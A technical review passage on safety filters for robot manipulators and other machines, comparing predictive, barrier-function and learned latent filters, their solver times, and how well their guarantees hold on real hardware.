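The proof also depends on the model. To allow for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan. The fraction by which they shrink the limits i steps ahead is

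ε_i = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the allowance, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback corrects a deviation. In their example, ε is 0.02 and ρ is 0.99. This shrinks the limits by 2% one step ahead and the terminal set, 20 steps ahead, by 38%. A longer horizon gives the robot more time to reach safety, but it also requires a larger margin.

They prove that for every choice of ε there is a model error small enough for the filter to keep the system safe with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't directly give that size, so they suggest finding it through many simulations. In their own simulation, a learning algorithm swung a pendulum up to 180 degrees within eight episodes without passing a limit of 185 degrees. The same policy broke the limits without the filter. A pendulum has only one joint, so this result supports the method but is little evidence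 that the filter is fast enough for an arm.

Even a small deviation from the assumptions can leave the filter without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimization that allows constraint violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. This optimization steers the system back towards the states in which the original filter works. The paper demonstrates this recovery in numerical examples.

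### How the action space changes the problem

Joint velocity commands give the simplest model:

q_(i+1) = q_i + Δt u_i

This is linear, and so are limits on joint position, speed and acceleration, since an acceleration limit restricts the difference between successive velocities. Without obstacles, the filter is therefore a quadratic program (QP). Because it plans the whole stop, it can also account for limited braking.

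Obstacles make the problem nonconvex, so the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. For example, if a forearm can pass a post on the left or on the right, the average of the two paths goes through the post. Solvers for such problems usually improve a starting guess step by step, so they may return a poor plan, or none, even when a good one exists on the other side of the obstacle.

With torque commands, the model is the equation of motion. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the state is the joint positions and velocities and the mass matrix depends on the posture. For a seven-joint arm, including the velocities increases the state from 7 numbers to 14, and the model is nonlinear even without obstacles. Torques also need frequent updates. If a wrist joint has an inertia of 0.02 kg·m², an excess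 torque of 1 Nm held for 50 milliseconds changes its speed by 2.5 rad/s.

For end-effector commands, the prediction has to include inverse kinematics:

q_(i+1) = q_i + Δt (J⁺(q_i) ν_i + q̇₀)

The Jacobian changes along the plan, so this model is also nonlinear. The filter also needs the null-space motion q̇₀ that the low-level controller will add. If the arm is compliant and doesn't follow its commanded velocity closely, the filter must also predict the controller's torques.

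For a horizon of half a second and a new command in every control cycle, the problem has the following size:

| Command | Rate | Steps | Commands to optimize | Predicted state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-effector velocity | 20 Hz | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Joint velocity | 20 Hz | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Joint torque | 1,000 Hz | 500 | 3,500 | 7,000 |

Collision limits apply at every planned step. With 21 spheres on the arm and 50 in the scene, as in Morton and Pavone's cluttered test, the filter must keep 1,050 pairs apart. This gives 10,500 constraints over ten steps and 525,000 over 500. Engineers can reduce these numbers by planning in longer steps than the robot executes, or by considering only the nearest obstacles.

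### Solver times on robot arms

*High-Frequency Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Manipulator* (Kleff, Meduri and colleagues, 2021) showed that MPC could compute torques 1,000 times a second on a real seven-joint arm. The arm, a KUKA iiwa, moved its hand back and forth between two targets. The controller used a full dynamics model and ran on an Intel Xeon W-2145 processor. It planned 0.9 seconds ahead in 30 steps of 30 milliseconds, so the solver had to find 210 torques instead of the 6,300 that one-millisecond steps would require. The solver used each solution as its starting guess for the next.

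To reach this speed, Kleff and colleagues did not strictly enforce the joints' position and velocity limits. They added a penalty to the cost function when a joint exceeded a limit, because solvers that enforce limits strictly would have taken longer. Their controller therefore has no safety guarantee, and they used it to perform a task, not to filter a policy. The experiment still supports looking ahead. When they shortened the horizon from 0.9 to 0.36 seconds, the joints hit their velocity limits more often.

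Solvers have become faster since then. *Accelerated gradient descent algorithm for MPC* (2024) reports iterations four times as fast as those of differential dynamic programming, the type of solver Kleff and colleagues used, and less than 1 ms per control cycle on a seven-joint arm. *MPCGPU* solves large systems of linear equations, the most computationally intensive part of the calculation, on a graphics card, which let it handle larger problems at higher rates in tracking tasks with a KUKA iiwa. *Full-Dynamics Real-Time Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Heavy-Duty Hydraulic Manipulator* (2025) generates trajectories in real time with limits in both joint space and Cartesian space. However, speed on tracking tasks does not guarantee that a solver will be fast enough when the robot must avoid many obstacles.

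*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on collision limits, from a simulated Franka arm reaching into a shelf. The simulation had 14 state variables, seven inputs and limits that prevented collisions. On one core of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor, a conventional solver's median time grew from 5.7 ms for a five-step horizon to 39 ms for 60 steps. Both medians are too slow for a 1,000 Hz torque loop, but they fit into the 50 ms between policy actions at 20 Hz.

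The median solve time doesn't show how long the slowest solves take. In a separate measurement with 20 steps, the solver took 35.3 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 270 ms, so a few decisions must have taken far longer than the rest. A filter with such a solver needs a stored plan long enough to cover the delay, or another way to stop the robot.

Morton and Pavone are more pessimistic, writing that MPC would be infeasible for moving an arm through their most cluttered scene because of its many nonconvex constraints. This is a judgment, since they did not run MPC on that scene. Clement and colleagues' timings support it at 1,000 Hz, because even a five-step plan took several milliseconds. At 20 Hz the question is open, because a shelf is a simpler scene than 50 scattered obstacles. Morton and Pavone's own barrier program can handle hundreds of constraints within a millisecond because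 it solves for a single command.

### Checking a plan instead of optimizing it

Checking a plan takes much less time than finding the best one, so Clement and colleagues avoid the solver almost entirely by training a neural network to output a complete sequence of 20 commands. The filter simulates the sequence on the model and accepts it if it satisfies all the limits, ends in the terminal set, and has an objective value at most slightly worse than that of the stored backup plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup. The filter then forms the next backup by removing the first command from whichever plan it chose and adding one from the terminal controller to the end.

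This took between 0.25 and 0.69 ms on the arm as the horizon grew from 5 to 60 steps, so even the longest plan would fit into a 1,000 Hz cycle. The times varied very little, averaging 0.383 ms at 20 steps with a standard deviation of 0.012 ms. The safety proof holds for any network, however badly trained, as long as the model is exact and the first backup plan is safe.

In the tests, the filter accepted 97.2% of the network's plans for the arm, and no episode violated a limit. Without the filter, 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes violated a limit across four simulated systems, including the arm. The high acceptance rate depended on the small tolerance, which let a plan score slightly worse than the backup on the control objective. Without that tolerance, the filter accepted only 4.4% of the arm's plans.

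The network contributed less to the result than these figures suggest. Each episode began with a backup plan from the conventional solver, and on the arm, following that plan without the network gave a cost no higher than solving the problem again at every step. The network helped when the initial plan was poor. When the arm started from a deliberately inefficient plan, its total cost exceeded that of conventional MPC by 71.3% without the network and by 5.3% with it.

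The network in these tests learned to imitate MPC, which requires a known goal and cost function. A VLA model has no such cost function, but the safety part of the proof doesn't use one. In principle, the same check could accept or reject an action chunk if the software extends the chunk with a motion into the terminal set. This would resemble the stopping trajectories that Kiemel and Kröger, and Thumm and Althoff, test, except that the backup could be any safe plan. However, the check discards a rejected chunk completely, whereas an optimizer might have needed to change only one joint's motion slightly.

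### Predicting the controller together with the machine

A filter can also save time by predicting how the robot responds to its low-level controller. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, did this for a 23-tonne construction machine whose gear and hydraulic pressures they could not measure. They first trained a neural network to follow speed commands at 100 Hz. With this controller running, the machine's speed v followed the commanded speed v_c roughly like a damped spring:

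v̈ = −2ξω v̇ − ω²(v − v_c)

A neural network model was too slow for the filter, so a model with two constants each for the speed and steering loops replaced it. The filter ran at 4 Hz and planned 15 steps, or 3.75 seconds, ahead, which required 30 speed and steering values. Planning the machine's four physical inputs at 100 Hz over the same period would have required 1,500 values.

The terminal set contains the states from which the machine can stop before reaching any obstacle. The spring model gives the stopping distance directly, and at a steady 2 m/s it is about 2.8 m. Roullier and colleagues add 0.5 m for delay and a further allowance for steering. They also enlarge every obstacle by the biggest prediction error in their recorded data. The safety proof assumes that the error will never be larger, but recorded data can't guarantee this on new ground.

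Three filter objectives gave different results for a loader on a simulated obstacle course. The standard objective, which considers only the change to the first command, made the loader's commands switch back and forth at the first obstacle, and the loader never got past it. Minimizing the changes to all 15 commands let the loader finish in 177 seconds, but with an average tracking error of 3.60 m. Tracking error is the distance from where the loader should have been at each moment, so it includes delay along the path as well as straying from it. An objective that also counted deviations from the policy's planned motion reduced the time to 137 seconds and the average error to 1.49 m. A filter for a VLA model can likewise compare its whole plan with the model's action chunk, instead of using the steps after the first action only to prove safety.

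On the real machine, the filter kept the loader about 0.5 m from the walls of a narrow passage, although the reference path ran close to the edge. New commands arrived every 0.28 seconds on average, slightly later than planned, and the longest gap was 0.59 seconds. These intervals include waiting time as well as solver time.

The same idea could work for an arm that accepts joint positions or hand poses. The filter would predict how each joint responds to a command and leave the torques to the controller. Roullier and colleagues show that this can let a filter use a long horizon and still run fast enough. But an arm's response changes when it picks up a load or presses on a surface, and the safety margin would have to cover those changes.

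### Choosing footholds

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of decisions even further by filtering a four-legged robot's walking policy through changes to where its feet should land. The policy runs at 50 Hz and converts the desired footholds into joint positions. The filter runs separately at about 3 Hz on an RTX 3090 graphics card and looks five footsteps ahead, or about 150 steps of a full physics simulation.

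If the simulation predicts a collision, the filter tries 512 random variations of the footholds. It moves targets that are inside obstacles to free ground, simulates each variation with the policy in the loop, and averages the variations, giving much more weight to the better ones. It repeats this three times. The filter changes only the footholds, but it can detect collisions of the body or legs because it simulates the whole robot.

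More computation did not make the robot safer. With one of the sampling methods, the results were as follows, each averaged over ten runs:

| Setting | Optimization time | Violations in the plan | Time steps with actual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of sampling | 111 ms | 13.5 | 30.9 |
| 3 rounds | 220 ms | 8.1 | 33.8 |
| 6 rounds | 570 ms | 8.4 | 50.8 |
| 4 footsteps ahead | 211 ms | 8.4 | 30.9 |
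| 6 footsteps ahead | 304 ms | 9.3 | 33.8 |
| 8 footsteps ahead | 605 ms | 10.0 | 42.5 |

Three rounds produced better plans than one, but after six the robot had moved so far that the plan was out of date. The differences between the faster settings are within the variation between runs, while the increase at around 600 ms is larger. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider this trade-off between plan quality and delay fundamental to filters that plan while the robot keeps moving. It would probably be worse for an arm working near a person, because the person also moves during the calculation.

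Many contacts remained because a leg can hit an object on its way to a safe foothold. The filter penalizes collisions, has no formal guarantee, and assumes that the positions of all obstacles are known. It led to fewer contacts than two other filters, one based on CBFs, but those modeled the robot as a simple vehicle, so the comparison is better evidence for using a detailed model than for using prediction. All trials on the real robot succeeded. Shirwatkar and colleagues leave manipulators to future work.

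### Policies with several plans

A policy may have more than one plan for completing its task, such as passing a box on the left or the right. A filter that stays close to the most likely plan can get stuck if an obstacle blocks that plan. X-Safe's arm got stuck in a similar way near the cylinder.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the plans at once. They represent the policy's output as a mixture of M bell-shaped distributions, each centered on a planned trajectory μ_m with a weight α_m and a spread Σ_m. The filter then looks for the safe trajectory x that is most likely under the whole mixture:

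minimize −log Σ_m α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

If an obstacle rules out the trajectories near the most likely plan, the solution can move to another plan without a separate switching rule. The number of unknowns does not depend on the number of plans.

They tested this on a simulated car that could park in any of four spaces. With a horizon of two seconds, the car reached a space in the following number of cases:

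| Filter | Preferred side blocked | Preferred side open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the most likely plan | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Filters each plan separately and picks one | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Uses the whole mixture | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

No filtered car collided, so the outcomes differed only in whether the car made progress. On a desktop computer with a Core i9-14900KS processor, the mixture filter took about 80 ms per step with four plans, within the 100 ms available. Filtering the plans separately took 237 ms in the blocked scenes and 351 ms in the open ones, even though the four programs ran in parallel.

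The car's model has only four state variables and two inputs, so these times would be longer for an arm. Jun and Joa use no terminal set, so recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. They also counted parking in any space as a success, but a robot told to pick up the red cup should not switch to a plan for the blue one. A designer would have to make sure that all the plans in the mixture serve the same instruction.

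### Computing the safe set in advance

For some systems, engineers can do most of the prediction before the robot starts. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, begin with a convex set Ω of states from which the system can stay within its limits forever. This can be the set of states in which a predictive filter has a solution. They then define

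h(x) = 1 − γ_Ω(x)

where γ_Ω(x) is the factor by which Ω has to grow or shrink for its edge to pass through x. At the center h is 1, and at the edge it is 0. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − s) h(x)

With s = 1, the filter only prevents the system from leaving Ω, and it often intervenes abruptly at the edge. With s = 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most 20% per step, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A standard predictive filter has no single setting that controls how early and how gently it intervenes.

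The result is a one-step QP that keeps the benefit of looking ahead. For an electric motor drive with two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues solved the QP for all possible states in advance and stored the solutions. Looking one up took at most 28.04 microseconds on a dSPACE controller, within the 150-microsecond cycle. For a simulated chain of five pendulums, with ten state variables, the filter took 3.4 ms per step. When they defined the set through an 80-step predictive controller for a simulated car, the filter took 5.95 ms because the optimization still had to include the plan.

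Wabersich and colleagues' method applies only to linear systems with convex limits. For an arm that accepts joint velocities or accelerations, this covers limits on joint position, speed and acceleration, including the need to brake in time. It doesn't cover the full torque dynamics, which are nonlinear, or collision limits, because the safe postures around an obstacle generally don't form a convex set.

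## Filters learned from data

The filters described so far check each command against a formula or a geometric simulation, for example by computing the distance between a forearm and a post. Spilling, toppling and dropping are much harder to express this way. An arm may touch a block, push it and even tilt it, as long as the block doesn't fall over. Whether candy spills from an open bag depends on the grip, the stiffness of the bag and the speed of the lift. But a person can easily recognize a spill in an image and label it as a failure. Learned filters start from such labels and use recorded or simulated experience to learn which earlier actions lead to failure.

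### Predicting whether failure is still avoidable

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images and the robot's own measurements into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from z and an action a. A second network, the failure classifier, learns from labeled images to output a number ℓ(z) that is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

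The classifier recognizes a spill only once it has happened. To intervene earlier, the filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It assigns each state a value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state after action a. V is the lowest margin ℓ that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose ℓ is 0.8, and the safest way to continue lowers it to 0.3 at worst. Then V is 0.3. If someone has just yanked the bag up by its closed end, ℓ may still be 0.8 because nothing has fallen out yet, but V is negative because every continuation ends in a spill.

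The latent state is too large to calculate V exactly, so reinforcement learning approximates V inside the world model, which avoids further candy spills on the real robot. The training also produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

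In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 80% over 50 runs.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy then tested the filter on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the filter on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which candy spilled. A policy trained on unsafe grasps spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single piece. A well-trained policy rarely spilled anything, and the filter did not impede it.

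### From switching to small corrections

The safety policy is not trained to complete the task, so switching to it often prevents the spill but leaves the bag on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed LatentCBF to make smaller corrections. Let Q(z, a) be the value of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible. Apart from a small margin for learning errors, LatentCBF looks for the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

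Q(z, a) ≥ α Q(z, a_safe)

where a_safe is the safety policy's action and α is between 0 and 1. If the safety policy's action has a value of 0.6 and α is 0.85, every action with a value of at least 0.51 is allowed.

This works only if Q distinguishes slightly risky actions from very risky ones. An ordinary classifier needs only the correct sign and a minimum margin, so ℓ is nearly flat on both sides of the failure boundary and jumps between them. Q then gives almost all actions the same high value until failure is imminent. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound on how steep V can be:

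L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of V and ℓ, γ is the discount factor (how much weight later steps get), and L_f is the largest factor by which one time step can magnify the difference between two states. If γL_f < 1, a smooth ℓ guarantees a smooth V. This condition probably fails for a tipping block, because small differences in its angle grow quickly. The bound does not prove that a steep ℓ must produce a steep V, so the evidence for that comes from experiments.

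To smooth ℓ, the researchers add a gradient penalty in training. They draw a line between a safe latent state and a failed one, pick a random point on it and penalize

(‖∇ℓ‖ − β)²

where β is the desired slope. As a result, ℓ rises steadily from failure to safety, although nobody has labeled how close each image is to a failure. For a simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest change in ℓ within one step from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier remained just as accurate.

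The filter has to judge actions close to the task policy's, but standard reinforcement learning mostly evaluates the safety policy's own actions, which may never include grasping the bag. LatentCBF therefore takes half of its training data from a task policy. Without this data, it allowed erratic motions and spilled candy in 20% of trials in a test with a prescribed unsafe lift. However, the filter may need retraining when the task policy changes.

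On the real arm, the researchers ran a diffusion policy 20 times from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF guided the arm to a safe lift in all 20 runs from the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. It stalled only in runs from one other position, where the policy had several ways of grasping the bag.

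### Searching for a safe action

Q is a neural network and usually isn't linear in the action, so a quadratic program can't find the nearest allowed action. LatentCBF therefore samples actions around the task policy's action and the safety policy's action, discards those that fail the condition, and executes the remaining action closest to the task policy's. If none remain, the safety policy takes over.

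The candy-bag policy outputs seven numbers, six for the hand's motion and one for the gripper. Scoring 7,600 samples took 9.6 ms on a workstation graphics card, which was possible only because Q scores an action directly. When the software instead predicted the next latent state for each sample, 30 samples took 115 ms and 50 exceeded the card's memory.

The search space grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. A grid with four values per dimension has about 16,000 points for seven dimensions, but 4.3 billion for a hand with 16 joints. Sampling near the two policies' actions requires fewer points but may miss a better correction elsewhere.

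A filter trained on end-effector motions can't evaluate joint torques, even though seven torques would be no more numerous than the candy-bag policy's outputs. The value it learns depends on the actions in its training data. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. Similarly, a filter trained on end-effector motions learns what happens when the low-level controller carries them out, but has no data on what a given torque does.

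The higher rate would cause further problems. The first candy-bag filter ran at 15 Hz, so a spill that develops over one second is 15 predictions away. At 1,000 Hz it would be 1,000 predictions away, with errors accumulating at each one. A search of about 10 ms would also take ten control cycles. Even on a humanoid, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) leaves joint control to the robot's onboard locomotion controller.

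### Learning without a world model

A filter can also learn Q directly by trial and error. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) give the robot up to one point for each safe step and a penalty for entering the unsafe region. A fixed penalty can fail because reinforcement learning discounts later events. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the penalty is 100 points. If a crash is unavoidable but 200 steps away, the penalty is discounted to about 13 points, while the steps before it can earn up to 87, so the state could still have a high value.

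Sue and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by γᵗ, where t is the time step of the crash. In the example, the penalty then counts for the full 100 points and outweighs anything the robot can earn before crashing. This makes the value positive when the robot can stay safe and negative when it can't. The filter executes the policy's action if its Q-value is above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q-value. The proof holds only for the exact Q-function, for which the threshold is zero. For a learned Q-function, the designer raises the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. The method kept a soft robotic limb, which is hard to model, inside a specified region. But the robot has to experience failures in training, and the suggested reward uses the distance to the unsafe region, which isn't available for a spill.

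Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, avoid both the threshold and the search. Their task policy moves an object to a desired pose within a 16-joint hand by sending joint position targets 20 times a second. The filter is a second network that adds a correction δ to each action. For every step in which the object stays in the hand, it earns

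r = 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

If w is 0.5 and the network changes every joint's action by 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, it gets 0.98 points instead of 1. Such a correction increases the total score if it keeps the object in the hand for longer. The network receives w as an input, so after training the user can still adjust how strongly it intervenes.

On the real hand, with motion capture to locate the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts. The share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%, which is unsurprising because the filter doesn't know the goal. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved a wineglass, whose pose the policy estimated poorly from real images.

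Chuang and colleagues also compared the learned correction with reachability-based filters, using a rubber duck in simulation:

| Filter | Goals reached | Drops per 100 goals | Average time to first drop or end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 | 154 s |
| Learned correction, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5 | 266 s |
| Reachability with a barrier condition | 82.0% | 4.8 | 230 s |
| Reachability with switching | 79.3% | 8.2 | 154 s |

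The barrier version searched only along the line between the task policy's action and the safety policy's, which is fast but excludes most possible corrections. The row shows the setting whose drop rate was closest to that of the learned correction. Chuang and colleagues suggest that reachability did worse because an object can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A reachability filter has to predict the slip before it intervenes, whereas the learned correction adjusts every action a little. The comparison covers only one object, and the filters used different training algorithms. The learned correction also has to be trained separately for each object and each task policy.

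### Constraints given as images or words

A latent filter normally prevents only the kind of failure it was trained on. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a different kind with an image, and treats latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained a single Q-function that takes a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", along with the camera images. The vision-language part of π0.5 converts both into the latent state.

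In a simulated pick-and-place task, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Using a separate filter for each obstacle gave a collision rate of 56% and a success rate of 54%. In a wiping task, the single filter reduced the collision rate only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

The wording of the constraint affected the filter. When the controller steered the arm towards an object in the pick-and-place scenes, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the constraint named the object and 74% if it didn't. For objects absent from the training data, the rates were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made little difference.

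The failure labels for training came from exact distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as a more general source of labels, but the most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of failures. A user can specify a new obstacle in words, but someone still has to define failure for the training data.

### Outside the training data

The main objection to learned filters is that nobody has verified the value in situations that the training data don't cover. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that even an exact solution would give assurance only with respect to the training data. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) accordingly treats latent filters as useful in practice but lacking strict guarantees.

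Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a filter that relies on a learned world model can classify an unsafe action as safe. Their model's training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove there, the car jumped to a safe place in the prediction, so the filter classified the action as safe. They therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The safety policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

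In a simulated task of pulling the middle block from a stack, this reduced failures to 20% of runs, compared with 30% for the original latent filter and 41% without a filter. It also changed 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to limit how often an error occurs. Here the method limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

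The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as in the training data. Disagreement stayed low there, and the earlier filters let the car crash. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state ẑ with the one computed from the next camera image. From recent errors they set a radius r, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the prediction:

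V_cautious = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

In the slippery area, the prediction errors grew, r increased, and the filter steered away in time. The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds r, provided that the run resembles the calibration data, but it doesn't ensure that V is correct.

Learned filters don't help if their sensors miss the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a Franka arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. In 17 of 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan before the wax overheated, while one that also had a thermal camera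 always lifted it. Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. Without a thermal camera, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often earlier than necessary.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Two filters, calibrated to allow spills in about 12% of runs with a full bottle, each allowed them in 14%. The filter that used only a camera blocked 82% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the one that used a camera and a touch sensor blocked 40%.

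## Whether the guarantees hold on a real robot

Safety proofs for filters assume that the low-level controller follows the filtered command, that a safe command always exists, that the barrier matches what the motors can do, and that the filter has exact and current data. No real arm meets all of these conditions. How much a failed condition matters depends on the action space, and some conditions have a weaker version that a real arm can meet.

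### Tracking the filtered command

In Morton and Pavone's fast straight-line test, the velocity-filtered arm lacked the torque to follow its commands, so the hand left its line but stayed in the safe region. It stayed safe partly by luck, since an arm with too little torque to turn as commanded may also be unable to stop in time.

Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, worked out when safety at the velocity level carries over to the full dynamics. Let e be the difference between the actual and the commanded joint velocities, and suppose the controller shrinks it exponentially at a rate λ:

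‖e(t)‖ ≤ M ‖e(0)‖ e^(−λt)

If the filter enforces a barrier with gain γ on the commanded velocity, the real arm satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γh − C M ‖e(0)‖ e^(−λt)

where C is the steepest slope of h. The last term is the effect of imperfect tracking. If λ > γ, it fades faster than the barrier lets the arm approach the limit, and h never becomes negative as long as

h(0) ≥ C M ‖e(0)‖ / (λ − γ)

This version of the starting condition comes from *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022), which applies the theorem to robot arms.

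Suppose a joint is 0.1 rad from its stop, the gain γ is 10 per second, M is 1, and the joint is moving towards the stop 0.5 rad/s faster than commanded. With λ = 20, the theorem requires a starting distance of at least 0.05 rad, so the joint is safe. With λ = 5, the theorem doesn't apply, and if the velocity error decays at exactly that rate, the joint crosses its limit after 0.14 seconds and overshoots by 0.0125 rad.

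For a simple velocity controller, λ is the controller's smallest gain divided by the largest inertia, so it changes with the load. A shoulder joint with a gain of 24 Nm·s/rad and an inertia of 2 kg·m² has a λ of 12 per second. When the hand picks up a 3 kg object 70 cm from the joint, the inertia rises to about 3.5 kg·m² and λ falls to 6.9. A filter with a gain of 10 then loses its guarantee, because λ has dropped below that gain.

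The method is called "model-free" because the filter needs no dynamics model, but Molnar and colleagues prove exponential tracking of a changing command only for a controller that uses the full model. For simpler controllers they prove a weaker property, input-to-state safety, which means the arm stays within a larger set that grows with the disturbance. In their simulation, a point mass with a tracking rate λ of 1 per second avoided two obstacles when the filter's gain γ was 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.5 it violated the limit, even though γ was still below λ, because its controller did not anticipate changes in the commanded velocity. Molnar and colleagues advise starting with a small gain and raising it gradually. With a gain of 0.2, a real drone and a real four-legged robot avoided obstacles at known positions.

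Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on an industrial arm that moves baskets in and out of deep fryers, among 36 modeled objects. The filter adapted stored motions to small changes in the scene and produced a collision-free trajectory in all 100 test cases. Computing a whole motion took 223 ms on average, compared with about 5.9 seconds for a conventional planner. But many industrial arms respond to commands with a long delay, so the software computed each trajectory in advance instead of filtering commands during the motion. The test is good evidence that barriers can handle detailed geometry, but it provides little evidence about how well an arm would track commands corrected during the motion.

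Later work, such as *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), still assumes exponential tracking. On commercial arms, λ is often unknown. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, therefore estimate it from recorded motions of a UR5e arm under its built-in velocity controller. A neural network learns a function that measures the tracking error, and a search finds the fastest rate of decay that fits the data. With m test trajectories, of which a share p violate the estimated decay condition, the true violation rate is at most

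p + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

with confidence 1 − δ. If 100 test trajectories contain no violation, the bound at 95% confidence is still 12%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 15,000 trajectories. The bound applies only to motions like those in the test, so a heavier payload calls for new data.

A filter can also account for the arm's momentum directly. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, include the kinetic energy K in the barrier:

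h_E = βh − K

Keeping h_E non-negative lowers the limit on the arm's kinetic energy as it nears the obstacle. With β = 20 J/m and 5 cm of clearance, the limit is 1 J, or about 0.7 m/s for an effective mass of 4 kg. This was demonstrated on a simulated six-joint arm. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proves that a related filter, which caps kinetic energy, never adds energy to the robot, whatever the nominal controller does.

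Torque filters depend much less on tracking, but they still assume that the motors deliver the commanded torque. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, cover this case by splitting the system into a slow part, such as the arm, and a fast part, such as the motor currents. The filter ignores the fast part but keeps a strict margin η:

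ḣ ≥ −α(h) + η

The complete system stays safe if the fast part settles quickly enough, and the proof covers more states as the fast part gets faster. For the joint with a gain of 10, a margin of 0.2 rad/s lowers the speed cap from 1 to 0.8 rad/s when the joint is 0.1 rad from its limit, and stops the joint 0.02 rad before the limit. The evidence so far comes from simulations of a two-joint arm with motor dynamics and a six-joint UR10e.

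End-effector filters depend most on this assumption. The hand must follow its command, and a filter that also protects the forearm must correctly predict how the low-level controller will move the elbow.

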